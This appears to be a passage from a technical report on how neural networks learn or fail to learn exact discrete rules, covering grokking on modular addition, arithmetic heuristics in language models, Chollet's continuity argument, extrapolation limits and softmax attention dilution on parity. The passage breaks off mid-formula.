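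Two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists, while single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues trace this to softmax. If the minimum has attention score s and each of n copies of the next-smallest number has score t, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if e^s > n·e^t. So s must exceed t by more than ln n, which is 2.3 for ten copies and 4.6 for a hundred.

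This is a problem for the view that the simplest solution generalises best. Whether a learned program works on longer inputs depends on which inputs it gets wrong and how common those inputs become as length increases. The explanation for finding a minimum is more tentative than the one for sorting, because Gatmiry and colleagues analysed the minimum-finding networks in less detail.

### Modular addition and late generalisation

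In some cases, training does find an exact method. The best-understood example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations like this one. Every number was a separate token with no digits, so the network could learn about it only from the equations in which it appeared. They trained one network on half of the table for division modulo 97, where the answer is the number that, multiplied by the second input, gives the first. The network was nearly perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of learning on the other half until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect there only after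 almost a million. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking. It did not happen for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where networks only memorised their training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

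The trained network places the numbers around each of several circles and adds them by adding angles. On one circle, each increase of 1 is a rotation of 14/113 of a full turn. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 modulo 113. After removing complete turns, 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn and 50 lies at 22/113. The two angles add up to 66/113, which is where 37 lies.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine. Writing w for the rotation per unit, it combines the two inputs with the usual identities:

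cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer and smaller for every other c.

One circle would leave little margin for error. On the circle just described, 45 is 1/113 of a turn away from 37, so its cosine is 0.998. The network gets a wider margin by adding the scores from five circles, with rotations of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. On the second circle, 45 lies almost opposite 37 and has a cosine of −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer, 37, would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

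Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with ablations. Removing any one of the five rotations from the output scores made the loss much higher. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

With this knowledge, they could follow the method as it formed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric method gradually took over on those pairs, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed high. The loss on unseen pairs fell sharply only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded. The network had therefore been building the correct method long before its accuracy jumped.

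According to Nanda and colleagues, the memorised answers fade because of weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks all weights and so favours whichever solution needs smaller ones. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar constraint, although Power and colleagues' division network eventually did. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the process as a competition between a memorising computation and a generalising one.

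### Several methods for one table

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention added angles, a method the paper calls the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, the networks usually learned a different method, called the Pizza.

The Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line through the centre and 3. The midpoints of all other pairs that make 6 lie on the same line. The network can therefore get the answer from the line that the midpoint is on.

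This fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some midpoints are so close to the centre that the lines are hard to distinguish. The networks therefore use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% for the complete network.

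Many networks used neither method. Among the one-layer transformers that solved the whole task, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles. Gatmiry and colleagues mention later work that treats some of the reportedly different methods as variants of a single algorithm, so the number of distinct methods is in dispute.

Researchers have also found the method of adding angles in other settings. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer learns multiplication modulo a prime number by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵. Both 3⁵ and 2 × 6 = 12 are equal to 5 modulo 7. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometric features in a network that produces its answers as images.

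### Why success on a closed table is not enough

All of these networks work on a fixed, finite set of inputs. Nanda and colleagues could check all 12,769 pairs, and a network that gets every pair right has no other inputs to fail on. Its answers are the same whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza. In sorting, however, the two sorting algorithms give different answers as soon as the lists get longer.

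A discrete rule has no such limit on its inputs. The network trained modulo 113 has 113 number tokens, each with its own vector, and no vector for 5,000. To reduce a 100-digit number modulo 113, it would have to read the digits. For example, it could work from left to right, multiplying the current remainder by 10, adding the next digit and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Training on the table does not teach the network this procedure. Grokking therefore shows that gradient descent can find an exact method for a finite table, but it provides little evidence about length generalisation.

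### Exact answers at one length

The digit-by-digit procedure is an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. Here the states are the 113 possible remainders. An RNN can follow an automaton by updating its state once per symbol, but a transformer usually has far fewer layers than its input has symbols, so it cannot use one layer per symbol.

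*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* shows how a transformer can correctly compute every state an automaton passes through on inputs of a given length, using far fewer layers than the input has symbols. The paper calls this a "shortcut", but "shallow solution" is a less confusing name because the computation makes no mistakes at that length.

One kind of shallow solution combines steps before computing the current state. In the remainder procedure, the digit 4 changes a remainder r into 10r + 4, and a 7 after it changes the result into 100r + 47, so a single step can replace the two. By combining neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, a network can process eight symbols in three rounds and a million symbols in 20. The paper proves that a transformer can simulate any automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

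A fixed number of layers is enough for many automata. A single layer can compute parity on inputs of a given length, since attention can count the ones and the rest of the layer can determine whether the count is odd. More generally, the paper builds fixed-depth solutions from two basic parts, a counter that restarts after reaching a set number and a memory that the input can overwrite. Flip-flop strings test only the memory, so transformers' scattered errors on them are errors in one of these basic parts.

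These proofs describe a separate network for each input length, and in the general fixed-depth construction the network becomes wider as the length increases. If a trained network computes parity from a count, its later part must switch between "even" and "odd" each time the count rises by 1. Training on strings of up to 40 symbols determines those switches only for counts up to 40. The transformer that tracked a walker around a circle of five places failed on long lists for a similar reason.

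In the paper's experiments, ordinary training produced shallow solutions for a wide variety of automata, but these generalised poorly to unseen lengths. The transformers also did worse than RNNs when the training data contained only some of the correct states. Failure on longer inputs is harder to test for than the failure in sorting, where a list of 16 consecutive integers exposes a single-stage sorter without making the input any longer. If a shallow solution is exact at length 40 but fails at length 100, tests at length 40 cannot reveal the failure.

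### Arithmetic in language models

The networks described so far were small and trained for one task. Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and the programs found inside them look less orderly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Pythia, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 answer short problems such as 226 − 68 immediately, without a chain of thought. Each number and answer was small enough to be a single token, which in the smaller Llama model meant no larger than 1,000.

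Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts that mattered by recording the model's internal values on one problem and inserting some of them while it worked on another. If inserting a part's values moved the answer towards the first problem's answer, they counted that part as important. A few attention heads brought the two numbers and the operation to the final position, and neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the answer. Each neuron computes one number from the vector at its position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

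Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active in subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Some others responded when the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics and assigned 91% of the important neurons to one or more types of them. Each heuristic leaves many answers possible, but several together can single one out. If one group of neurons favoured answers from 150 to 180, another favoured answers ending in 8, and a third favoured answers below 165, only 158 would satisfy all three.

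To test whether the model depended on the heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Average accuracy on problems to which that heuristic applied fell by 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling an equal number from heuristics that did not apply.

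The trigonometric method also adds up partial evidence, since no single circle reliably identifies the answer. But each circle follows the same formula for all 12,769 pairs, whereas a heuristic neuron may respond to most problems with an even first number and miss some. These gaps follow no rule that would let a person predict which sums will fail.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by comparing 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Both the difference in support and the sample were small, so this is weak evidence about why any particular sum fails.

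Nikankin and colleagues also found no sign of grokking in Pythia, the one model whose training they could follow. The heuristics built up gradually from the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, and they accounted for most of the model's accuracy throughout. The researchers found no evidence that the heuristics had replaced another method or were being replaced by one.

Later work suggests that the heuristics are not tied to one way of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identified the neurons most important for arithmetic written in symbols, in code and as word problems. The three sets overlapped most when they had about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they were larger. This points to a small shared core, with other neurons specialised for each format.

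These results don't prove that language models can only do arithmetic by heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic themselves, and they acknowledge that human categories may miss the abstractions a model uses. They also point out that column addition depends on separate digits, whereas these models receive a whole number as one token. A model that receives digits one at a time could have learned something closer to the rule. Even for the models they studied, the experiments covered only a limited set of small numbers. Larger numbers span several tokens, and a neuron that makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely provides no way to carry from one token to the next.

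## Can a smooth function follow a discrete rule?

The heuristics inside language models are approximate, unlike column addition, which is exact, possibly because a neural network computes a continuous function. The network's output changes gradually with its input, but the output of a discrete rule can jump when a single symbol changes. François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that neural networks therefore cannot learn most programs.

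### Chollet's argument

Gradient descent works from rates of change, so the network must be differentiable, meaning its output has a definite rate of change everywhere. Chollet infers that a network can only move its inputs through space smoothly and continuously. He compares the data to a crumpled paper ball, and each layer to one movement of the hands that uncrumple it. He says that most programs are not continuous deformations of this kind. He concluded that programming, long-term planning and algorithmic data manipulation were out of reach for deep learning, however much data engineers supplied.

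Chollet gave three reasons why a network might fail to learn a program. There may be no network of practical size that computes it. There may be one, but its transformation may be too complex to learn. Or the right training data may not exist. Showing that a suitable network exists would rule out only the first reason, since the other two are about learning rather than what networks can represent.

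Chollet imagined training a network on hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written for it. He predicted that the network still could not generate the codebase from a description. That prediction has failed, since language models now write large working programs from written requests. In the 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel had already objected that ChatGPT would build a program from a specification. Chollet replied that it could do so only if many examples of such a program existed online.

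The failed forecast does not settle the argument about discrete rules, because a model can write a program without executing it. When a model writes "a + b", the computer that runs the code does the addition.

Chollet has since emphasised learning more. He told Patel that language models can encode solution programs "just fine" for tasks they have seen, but fail when an unfamiliar task requires a new program. The third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, says that one could to some extent reason by embedding discrete programs in smooth surfaces, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. But the same chapter repeats his claim that networks are limited in what they can represent, and in the interview he said their generalisation is limited because the model is a curve.

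The textbook also says that a network trained to sort lists of five numbers would need complete retraining to sort lists of ten. But Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly without retraining.

### What continuous functions can represent

Continuity is less restrictive than it may seem, because a continuous function can fold its input space even though it cannot tear it. For example, the four possible two-bit strings can be placed at the corners of a square. The strings with odd parity, 01 and 10, are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the even ones. Folding the square along the diagonal from 00 to 11 brings the two odd corners together, and a straight line can then separate them from the even ones.

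As a formula, this fold is |a − b|, which is 1 for the odd strings and 0 for the even ones. A network can compute it with two neurons of a common type called ReLU. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes on a positive result unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise:

|a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Repeated folding can also separate even whole numbers from odd ones. For any whole number x from 0 to 128, the first fold replaces x with |x − 64|, and the next five do the same with 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 in turn. Each of these folds subtracts an even number, so x stays odd or even, and the result always ends up between 0 and 2. A last fold, |x − 1|, gives 1 if the original number was even and 0 if it was odd. For 99, the successive results are 35, 3, 13, 5, 1, 1 and 0. The seven folds take only 14 neurons, and each further fold doubles the range.

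Language models have even more freedom, because their inputs are symbols. Training can put the vectors for 6 and 7 far apart or, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, around a circle. At the output, the model chooses one token from a list of scores, and a small change in the scores can change the choice when two are nearly equal. The continuous function only has to map one set of separate points to another.

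A smooth function can give any answers we choose at finitely many separate points. To build one, we place a smooth bump at each point, with the required answer as its height, and make it narrow enough not to overlap its neighbours. The sum of the bumps then gives every answer exactly. Strings of n bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and any two corners are at least 1 apart, so there is room for a bump around each. A smooth function can therefore follow any discrete rule on inputs of limited length.

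But this construction is a lookup table, with one bump for each of the 2^n strings, or about a trillion bumps for 40 bits. A smaller network has to use the structure of the rule, which it can do by copying the logic gates of an ordinary computer. For two bits a and b, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it is an AND gate. A NOT gate is 1 − a. These two gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit, and a circuit becomes a network with roughly one neuron per gate, plus some that carry values from one layer to the next.

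If a procedure takes a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the length of its input, its circuits also have polynomial size. The same is then true of the networks that copy them. Addition, parity, sorting and tracking a state with a fixed set of values all meet this condition. For binary addition, let s be the sum of the two bits in a column and the incoming carry. The column then needs only two ReLU neurons to produce its outgoing carry:

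carry = max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2)

The digit to write down is s minus twice the carry. Transformers can be small too. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* relays a report that two AI coding systems, Claude and Codex, trained a model with fewer than 1,000 weights to add ten-digit numbers.

Chollet's claim that most tasks have no network of practical size is true of arbitrary tables of answers. There are 2^(2^n) ways to assign a yes or no to every string of n bits, which is far more than the number of small networks with weights of ordinary precision. It is also far more than the number of short computer programs, so the limitation is not specific to networks. The rules discussed in this report are exceptions because short programs can compute them.

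The universal approximation theorem extends these constructions to continuous functions in general. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, cite several proofs of it from 1989. One version considers a continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. There is then a network N, with a single layer of neurons between input and output, such that

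|N(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K.

If the answers are whole numbers and ε is less than one half, rounding the output makes every answer exact. The theorem doesn't limit how many neurons this takes or guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights. It also applies only inside K, so two networks that are equally accurate there can have completely different outputs elsewhere.

A discrete rule applies to inputs of any size, so no bounded region contains them all. To follow the rule everywhere, a network generally needs resources that grow with the input, such as the extra steps an RNN takes on a longer string. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) describes such a result for networks that work on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links. Each node has a vector and repeatedly updates it using its neighbours' vectors. If every node has a unique label and the update functions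 are powerful enough, such a network can compute anything that a computer can on a connected graph. It needs enough rounds of updates for information to cross the graph, and vectors of unlimited width.

Without the labels, a graph network cannot distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate triangles. In both cases, every node has two neighbours identical to it, so all the nodes update in the same way. This limit on what graph networks can represent comes from the symmetry of their updates, not from smoothness.

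### Outside the training range

Smoothness becomes a problem when a network has to apply a rule to numbers larger than those in training. Suppose a ReLU network receives a whole number as a single input and learns to tell odd from even on the numbers 0 to 99. An output above 0.5 means "odd". To get all 100 right, the output has to cross 0.5 at least 99 times, once between each number and the next. A network with one layer of neurons between input and output can do this with 98 neurons but no fewer, because each neuron adds at most one bend and a straight piece crosses the threshold at most once.

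Beyond the last bend, the output is a straight line, so it can cross 0.5 at most once more. After that, the network classifies every larger number the same way. Odd and even numbers alternate, so it is right about half the time. The folding network fails in the same way. Its output is x − 127 for every x from 128 upwards, so it classifies all of these numbers as even.

No choice of weights avoids this failure, since a ReLU network with finitely many neurons has finitely many bends. Chollet's claim about representation is therefore correct for whole numbers presented as a single quantity, but the failure depends on that presentation. If the network received the decimal digits and could always identify the last one, it would only have to learn ten cases to handle numbers of any length.

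The number of bends does not determine how far from the training data the output becomes straight. Xu and colleagues studied this distance for networks trained by gradient descent. Their first theorem assumes a network with two layers of weights, ReLU neurons between them and a squared-error loss. It also assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. In this regime, training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older statistical method that makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs.

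Now pick any direction v from the origin and move a distance t along it. The theorem states that, for any further distance h,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h as t → ∞,

where f is the trained network and β is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε. Far from the origin, the output along any direction is therefore close to a straight line.

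Each ReLU neuron contributes at most one bend along the way. Beyond that bend, its contribution is either zero or a straight line. An infinitely wide network always has some bends farther out, but the share of neurons that bend beyond distance t shrinks roughly as 1/t.

Real networks do not satisfy these assumptions, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs of trained networks outside the training range, the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The outputs became straight almost immediately outside the range, across various network depths, widths and training settings. The networks could fit quadratic functions, cosines and square roots inside the range but failed to extend them beyond it. They did much better with functions that were straight along every direction from the origin.

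The second theorem gives a condition for success. Suppose the target is linear, so that g(x) = β·x for a fixed list of coefficients β, and the training distribution covers a connected region that includes points in every direction from the origin. Then, under the same assumptions about the network and its training, f(x) approaches β·x for every x, however far away, as the number of training examples grows. With d inputs, 2d examples are enough if they lie in both directions along d perpendicular axes.

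Adding two numbers is a linear function when the network receives each number as a quantity, since a + b has the coefficients 1 and 1. But ordinary training sums do not meet the theorem's condition, because pairs of positive numbers cover only a quarter of the directions in the plane. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks that learned linear functions from data covering only some directions had much larger errors outside the training range.

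Even a linear rule requires precision if the answer must be exact. If a network outputs 1.001 × (a + b), rounding gives the right sum up to about 500 and the wrong one above that. Making the error in the slope a thousand times smaller would only raise the limit to about 500,000. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), which argues that general intelligence requires exact learning, observes that transformers in two studies of multi-digit addition and multiplication never reached perfect length generalisation, despite changes designed for these tasks.

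Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the function inside each neuron resembled the function being learned. Networks with cosine neurons could extend a cosine, for example. They would be suited to telling odd numbers from even ones, because (1 + cos(πx))/2 is 1 for every even number and 0 for every odd one. But if training got the frequency wrong by 0.1%, the answers would be wrong for nearly all numbers between 500 and 1,500. The researchers also found cosine networks hard to train when there were many inputs, so they tested them with only one or two.

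### Building in the nonlinear step

The two theorems also suggest why some graph networks have worked on graphs much larger than those in training. Xu and colleagues' main example is finding the shortest route from a starting node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves this problem in rounds. In each round, it updates the distance to every node u by considering each of its neighbours v:

new distance to u = the minimum over v of (distance to v + length of the link from v to u)

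Suppose u has two neighbours, one at distance 3 with a link of length 5 and one at distance 7 with a link of length 2. The candidates are 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 2 = 9, so the new distance is 8.

A graph network has nearly the same structure. In each round, a small network computes a message from each neighbour, and the node then combines the messages. If the node takes their minimum, the small network only has to learn to add a distance and a length, which is a linear function and can carry over to distances far outside the training range. But if the node adds up the messages, as in the usual design, the small network has to learn a nonlinear function that makes the sum reproduce the minimum. The first theorem predicts that the small network will not extend most such functions correctly beyond the training range.

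Xu and colleagues call this principle linear algorithmic alignment. The designer builds the nonlinear steps of an algorithm into the network, so the trained parts only have to learn linear functions. A minimum is itself continuous, so such a network still satisfies Chollet's premise. The usual design failed to extrapolate because gradient descent had to learn the minimum from examples in a limited range, not because the network was continuous.

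A proof and experiments support the principle. The proof concerns finding the largest number of links at any node in a graph. It shows that a one-layer graph network that takes a maximum over the nodes learns this task if the training graphs are varied enough, again assuming an infinitely wide network and identical features at every node. Training only on rings would not be enough, because every node in a ring has exactly two links.

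On graphs with unfamiliar structures, link lengths and node features, networks with the right operation built in had much smaller errors than networks that added their messages. Building in the operation made less difference within the training range, so tests limited to that range would have understated its value. For shortest routes, errors were also larger when the training graphs had very few or very many links.

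Changing the input can have the same effect as changing the network. To predict how objects move under gravity, a network normally has to learn the nonlinear relationship between force, mass and distance. Xu and colleagues calculated the nonlinear part of the formula in advance and supplied the result as an input. The network's predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved, even though this added no new information.

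These results have two limitations for the study of discrete rules. First, Xu and colleagues measured average percentage error, not whether answers were exactly right. An error of 1% would be small for a physical prediction, but it could make the longer of two nearly equal routes look shorter. Second, someone has to know which operation to build in. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this often takes expert knowledge or a search through many designs.

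Some researchers have tried to build arithmetic into the network. Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 unit by Trask and colleagues and 2020 work by Madsen and Johansen. The 2018 unit adds and subtracts with weights that it pushes towards −1, 0 and 1. If training reached these values exactly, the unit would add numbers of any size without error. Training adjusts two values, p and q, for each weight. The unit then calculates the weight by multiplying tanh(p), which ranges from −1 to 1, by σ(q), which ranges from 0 to 1.

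Both functions flatten out as they approach their limits, so each step of gradient descent changes a weight less the closer it gets to 1. The unit has the exact solution built in, but a weight would reach exactly 1 only if p and q were infinite.

To multiply, the same unit adds logarithms and then raises e to the sum, since ab = e^(ln a + ln b). Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the unit ignores signs. The slope of ln x is 1/x, which is 10,000 at x = 0.0001, so inputs near zero can produce huge and unstable training steps. Small errors in the weights also matter more as numbers grow. With a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, an input of 1,000 counts as about 933, and an input of a million counts as about 871,000.

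Madsen and Johansen avoid logarithms by multiplying factors of the form wx + 1 − w, one for each input x. A weight w of 1 includes the input in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1. But the product can be very far from the target when training begins. If ten inputs all equal 10 and every weight starts at 0.5, the output is 5.5^10, or about 25 million. If the task is to multiply just two of the inputs, the right answer is 100. The starting weights therefore matter, even though the correct solution is simple.

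### Small errors over many steps

Small errors can also build up when a network repeats an operation. RNNs can process inputs of any length, but as *Deep Learning with Python* points out, they carry information from one step to the next as points in a continuous space. Each step may move the point slightly further from where it should be.

Consider an RNN that computes parity with a single number as its state, where +1 means even and −1 means odd. Each 1 in the string should reverse the sign. Suppose the trained network handles the signs correctly but also shrinks the state by 2% at every step. Its size after t steps is then 0.98^t. If there is noise of about 0.05 when the network reads the state, it can no longer tell the sign reliably once the state is smaller than that. The number of steps this takes is

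ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3,

so the state falls below the noise at step 149. After 40 steps its size is still 0.45, which means that a network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols could answer all of them correctly. Reducing the shrinkage to 0.2% would delay the failure to step 1,497 but would not prevent it. A state that grew by 2% a step would also cause trouble, since it would be about 20,000 times too large after 500 steps.

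States can drift in direction as well as size. A network could follow a walker around a circle of five places by turning its state 72 degrees for each step forward. If it learned to turn 72.1 degrees instead, the state would be off by 36 degrees after 360 steps forward, halfway between the correct place and the next one. Correcting the size of the state would not help, because the error is in the angle.

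The remedy is to correct the state before its errors become large. If the parity network replaced every positive state with +1 and every negative one with −1, a state of 0.98 would return to 1 at each step, so the shrinkage would not accumulate. Noise of 0.05 per step would not accumulate either, because it is too small to change the sign.

A smooth function such as tanh(2s) can make this correction. If a network applies it repeatedly to a positive state s, the state settles at about 0.957, and a negative state settles at about −0.957. Near these values, each step reduces an error to about a sixth of its size. Even if every step adds noise of up to 0.05, a state that starts at 0.957 stays within 0.07 of it. To compute parity, the network can apply the same function and reverse the sign whenever it reads a 1. A smooth function can therefore hold a bit of information for any number of steps,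 as long as it is steep between the two values and nearly flat around each of them.

Digital computers rely on the same principle. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, but each logic gate pushes its output back towards one of two levels, so small disturbances do not pass from gate to gate. Delétang and colleagues' results suggest that training can find similar solutions. Their best plain RNN computed parity perfectly, even on strings of 500 symbols. A state that lost 2% at each step would have shrunk to about 0.00004 of its original size by the end of such a string.

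The flatness that removes errors also makes training harder. To learn from a mistake at the end of a string, gradient descent has to calculate how a small change in an early state would have affected the final answer. If each step shrinks a small change to a sixth of its size, less than one part in a thousand trillion of it remains after 20 steps. With an exact snap to +1 or −1, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent gets no information through that step. Researchers have trained models with discrete states, but they need methods that get around the zero slope.

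When a language model writes out its intermediate steps, choosing each token removes any small errors inside the network that don't change the choice. The next step starts from a definite digit rather than a vector somewhere between two digits, although the model can still choose the wrong digit.

In a transformer that answers without written steps, a state could drift only across the fixed stack of layers. Smoothness affects such a transformer in another way, because one symbol may barely change an average over a long input, as in Delétang and colleagues' walker task.

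## Why do transformers struggle when every symbol of the input matters?

Parity is the extreme case of this problem, because flipping any bit changes the answer, however long the string is. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, transformers did no better than chance on the parity of longer strings, while the best recurrent networks made no errors. Mathematical results since 2019 explain much of why the transformers failed.

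### How attention dilutes one symbol

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a limit on how much a single symbol can matter. The result applies to a transformer with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers that reads its answer from the last position. If one symbol elsewhere in an input of n symbols changes, the vector at the last position changes by at most K/n, where K is a constant that depends on the weights.

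The proof follows the change through the layers. Fixed weights keep every attention score between −A and A, so softmax gives no position a share above e^(2A)/(n − 1). With A = 2, the largest possible share is about 5.5% for 1,000 symbols and 0.055% for 100,000. Before the first layer, only the vector at the changed position differs. Every other position then receives at most that share of the difference. The rest of each layer can magnify a difference only by a limited factor, so after any fixed number of layers the change at the last position is still O(1/n).

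A recurrent network has no such limit, since changing one early bit can reverse its state at every later step.

A transformer gives nearly the same output for two long strings that differ in one bit, even though their parities are opposite. The probabilities it gives to "even" and "odd" must therefore both approach 50% as the strings get longer. However, Hahn's bound does not limit accuracy, because a transformer that gives the right answer a probability of 50.001% is still right.

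Sharper attention would not solve the problem. Hahn also studied hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. He proved that one can always fix a small share of the bits so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others. In a long enough string, some of the remaining bits then have no effect on the output, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

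### Dispersion

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a related result about the attention shares themselves. Softmax can divide the scores by a temperature θ before it converts them, and a lower temperature concentrates the shares on the highest scores. If the gap between the highest and lowest score is never more than δ, each share α satisfies

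(1/n)·e^(−δ/θ) ≤ α ≤ (1/n)·e^(δ/θ).

Each token's share of attention shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens, n, grows. This effect is called dispersion. It has been proved to happen in every attention head that reads the whole input, provided that the temperature is above zero and the input vectors come from a finite set. In the language model Gemma 2B, the average gap between the highest and lowest attention scores on a text of about 4,000 tokens was 5.7. At a temperature of 1, a head with that gap can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention.

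Dispersion reduces accuracy most when the answer depends on one item. Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention was too spread out raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%.

In a similar task, a network trained in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096 items. With the softmax temperature set to zero, so that only the best-scoring candidates counted, the same weights were right on at least 99.96% of sets of every size. The network had learned the right comparisons, but at its normal temperature the softmax also gave weight to lower-scoring candidates, which led to wrong answers.

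Parity, by contrast, requires a transformer to attend to every position. Attending equally to all n positions lets it count the ones, since the average of the bits is the number of ones divided by n. The difficulty is then that one extra 1 changes this average by only 1/n but must reverse the answer.

### A transformer that computes parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand and proved that it computes parity for strings of any length. In tests on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits, it made no errors.

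The transformer places a marker at position 0, before the string, so the five-bit string 10110 occupies n = 6 positions. The first layer attends equally to all of them and computes k/n, where k is the number of ones (here, 3/6). The positional encoding supplies i/n at each position i, so three ReLU neurons can compare the two values and produce a signal of size 1/n only where i = k, which is position 3 for 10110.

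The network now only has to determine whether the signal is at an odd or an even position. The second layer has one head that attends more to odd positions and another that attends more to even ones. Subtracting the second head's output from the first's gives a positive number if k is odd and a negative number if it is even.

When n is even, the size of this number is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With c = 1, the network gives "odd" a probability of 51.1% for 10110 and 50.004% for a 99-bit string with an odd number of ones. Every answer is right, but the probabilities approach one half as the strings get longer, as Hahn's bound requires.

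Layer normalisation can stop the probability of the right answer from falling as strings get longer. This standard component of transformers subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, it enlarges even a tiny result to a fixed size, which let Chiang and Cholak bring the probability as close to 1 as they liked at every length. In practice ε is always above zero, so the probability still falls on long enough strings.

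Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encoding as their own solution, but none learned parity in any of the many settings they tried. They then varied the single weight in their solution that computes k/n. The loss was lowest at the correct value of 1 and oscillated rapidly on either side.

The construction explains the oscillation. If this weight is w instead of 1, the signal for a string with k ones appears near position wk. With 50 ones, a weight of 1.02 moves the signal to position 51 and makes the answer wrong, and a weight of 1.04 moves it to position 52 and makes the answer right again. With 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 is enough to make the answer wrong.

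### Average sensitivity

To find out whether every transformer that computes parity is this fragile, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, used a measure called average sensitivity. For a rule with two possible answers, it is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. Write f(x) for the answer to the string x, and xⁱ for x with its i-th bit flipped. If bits and answers take the values −1 and 1, the sensitivity at x is

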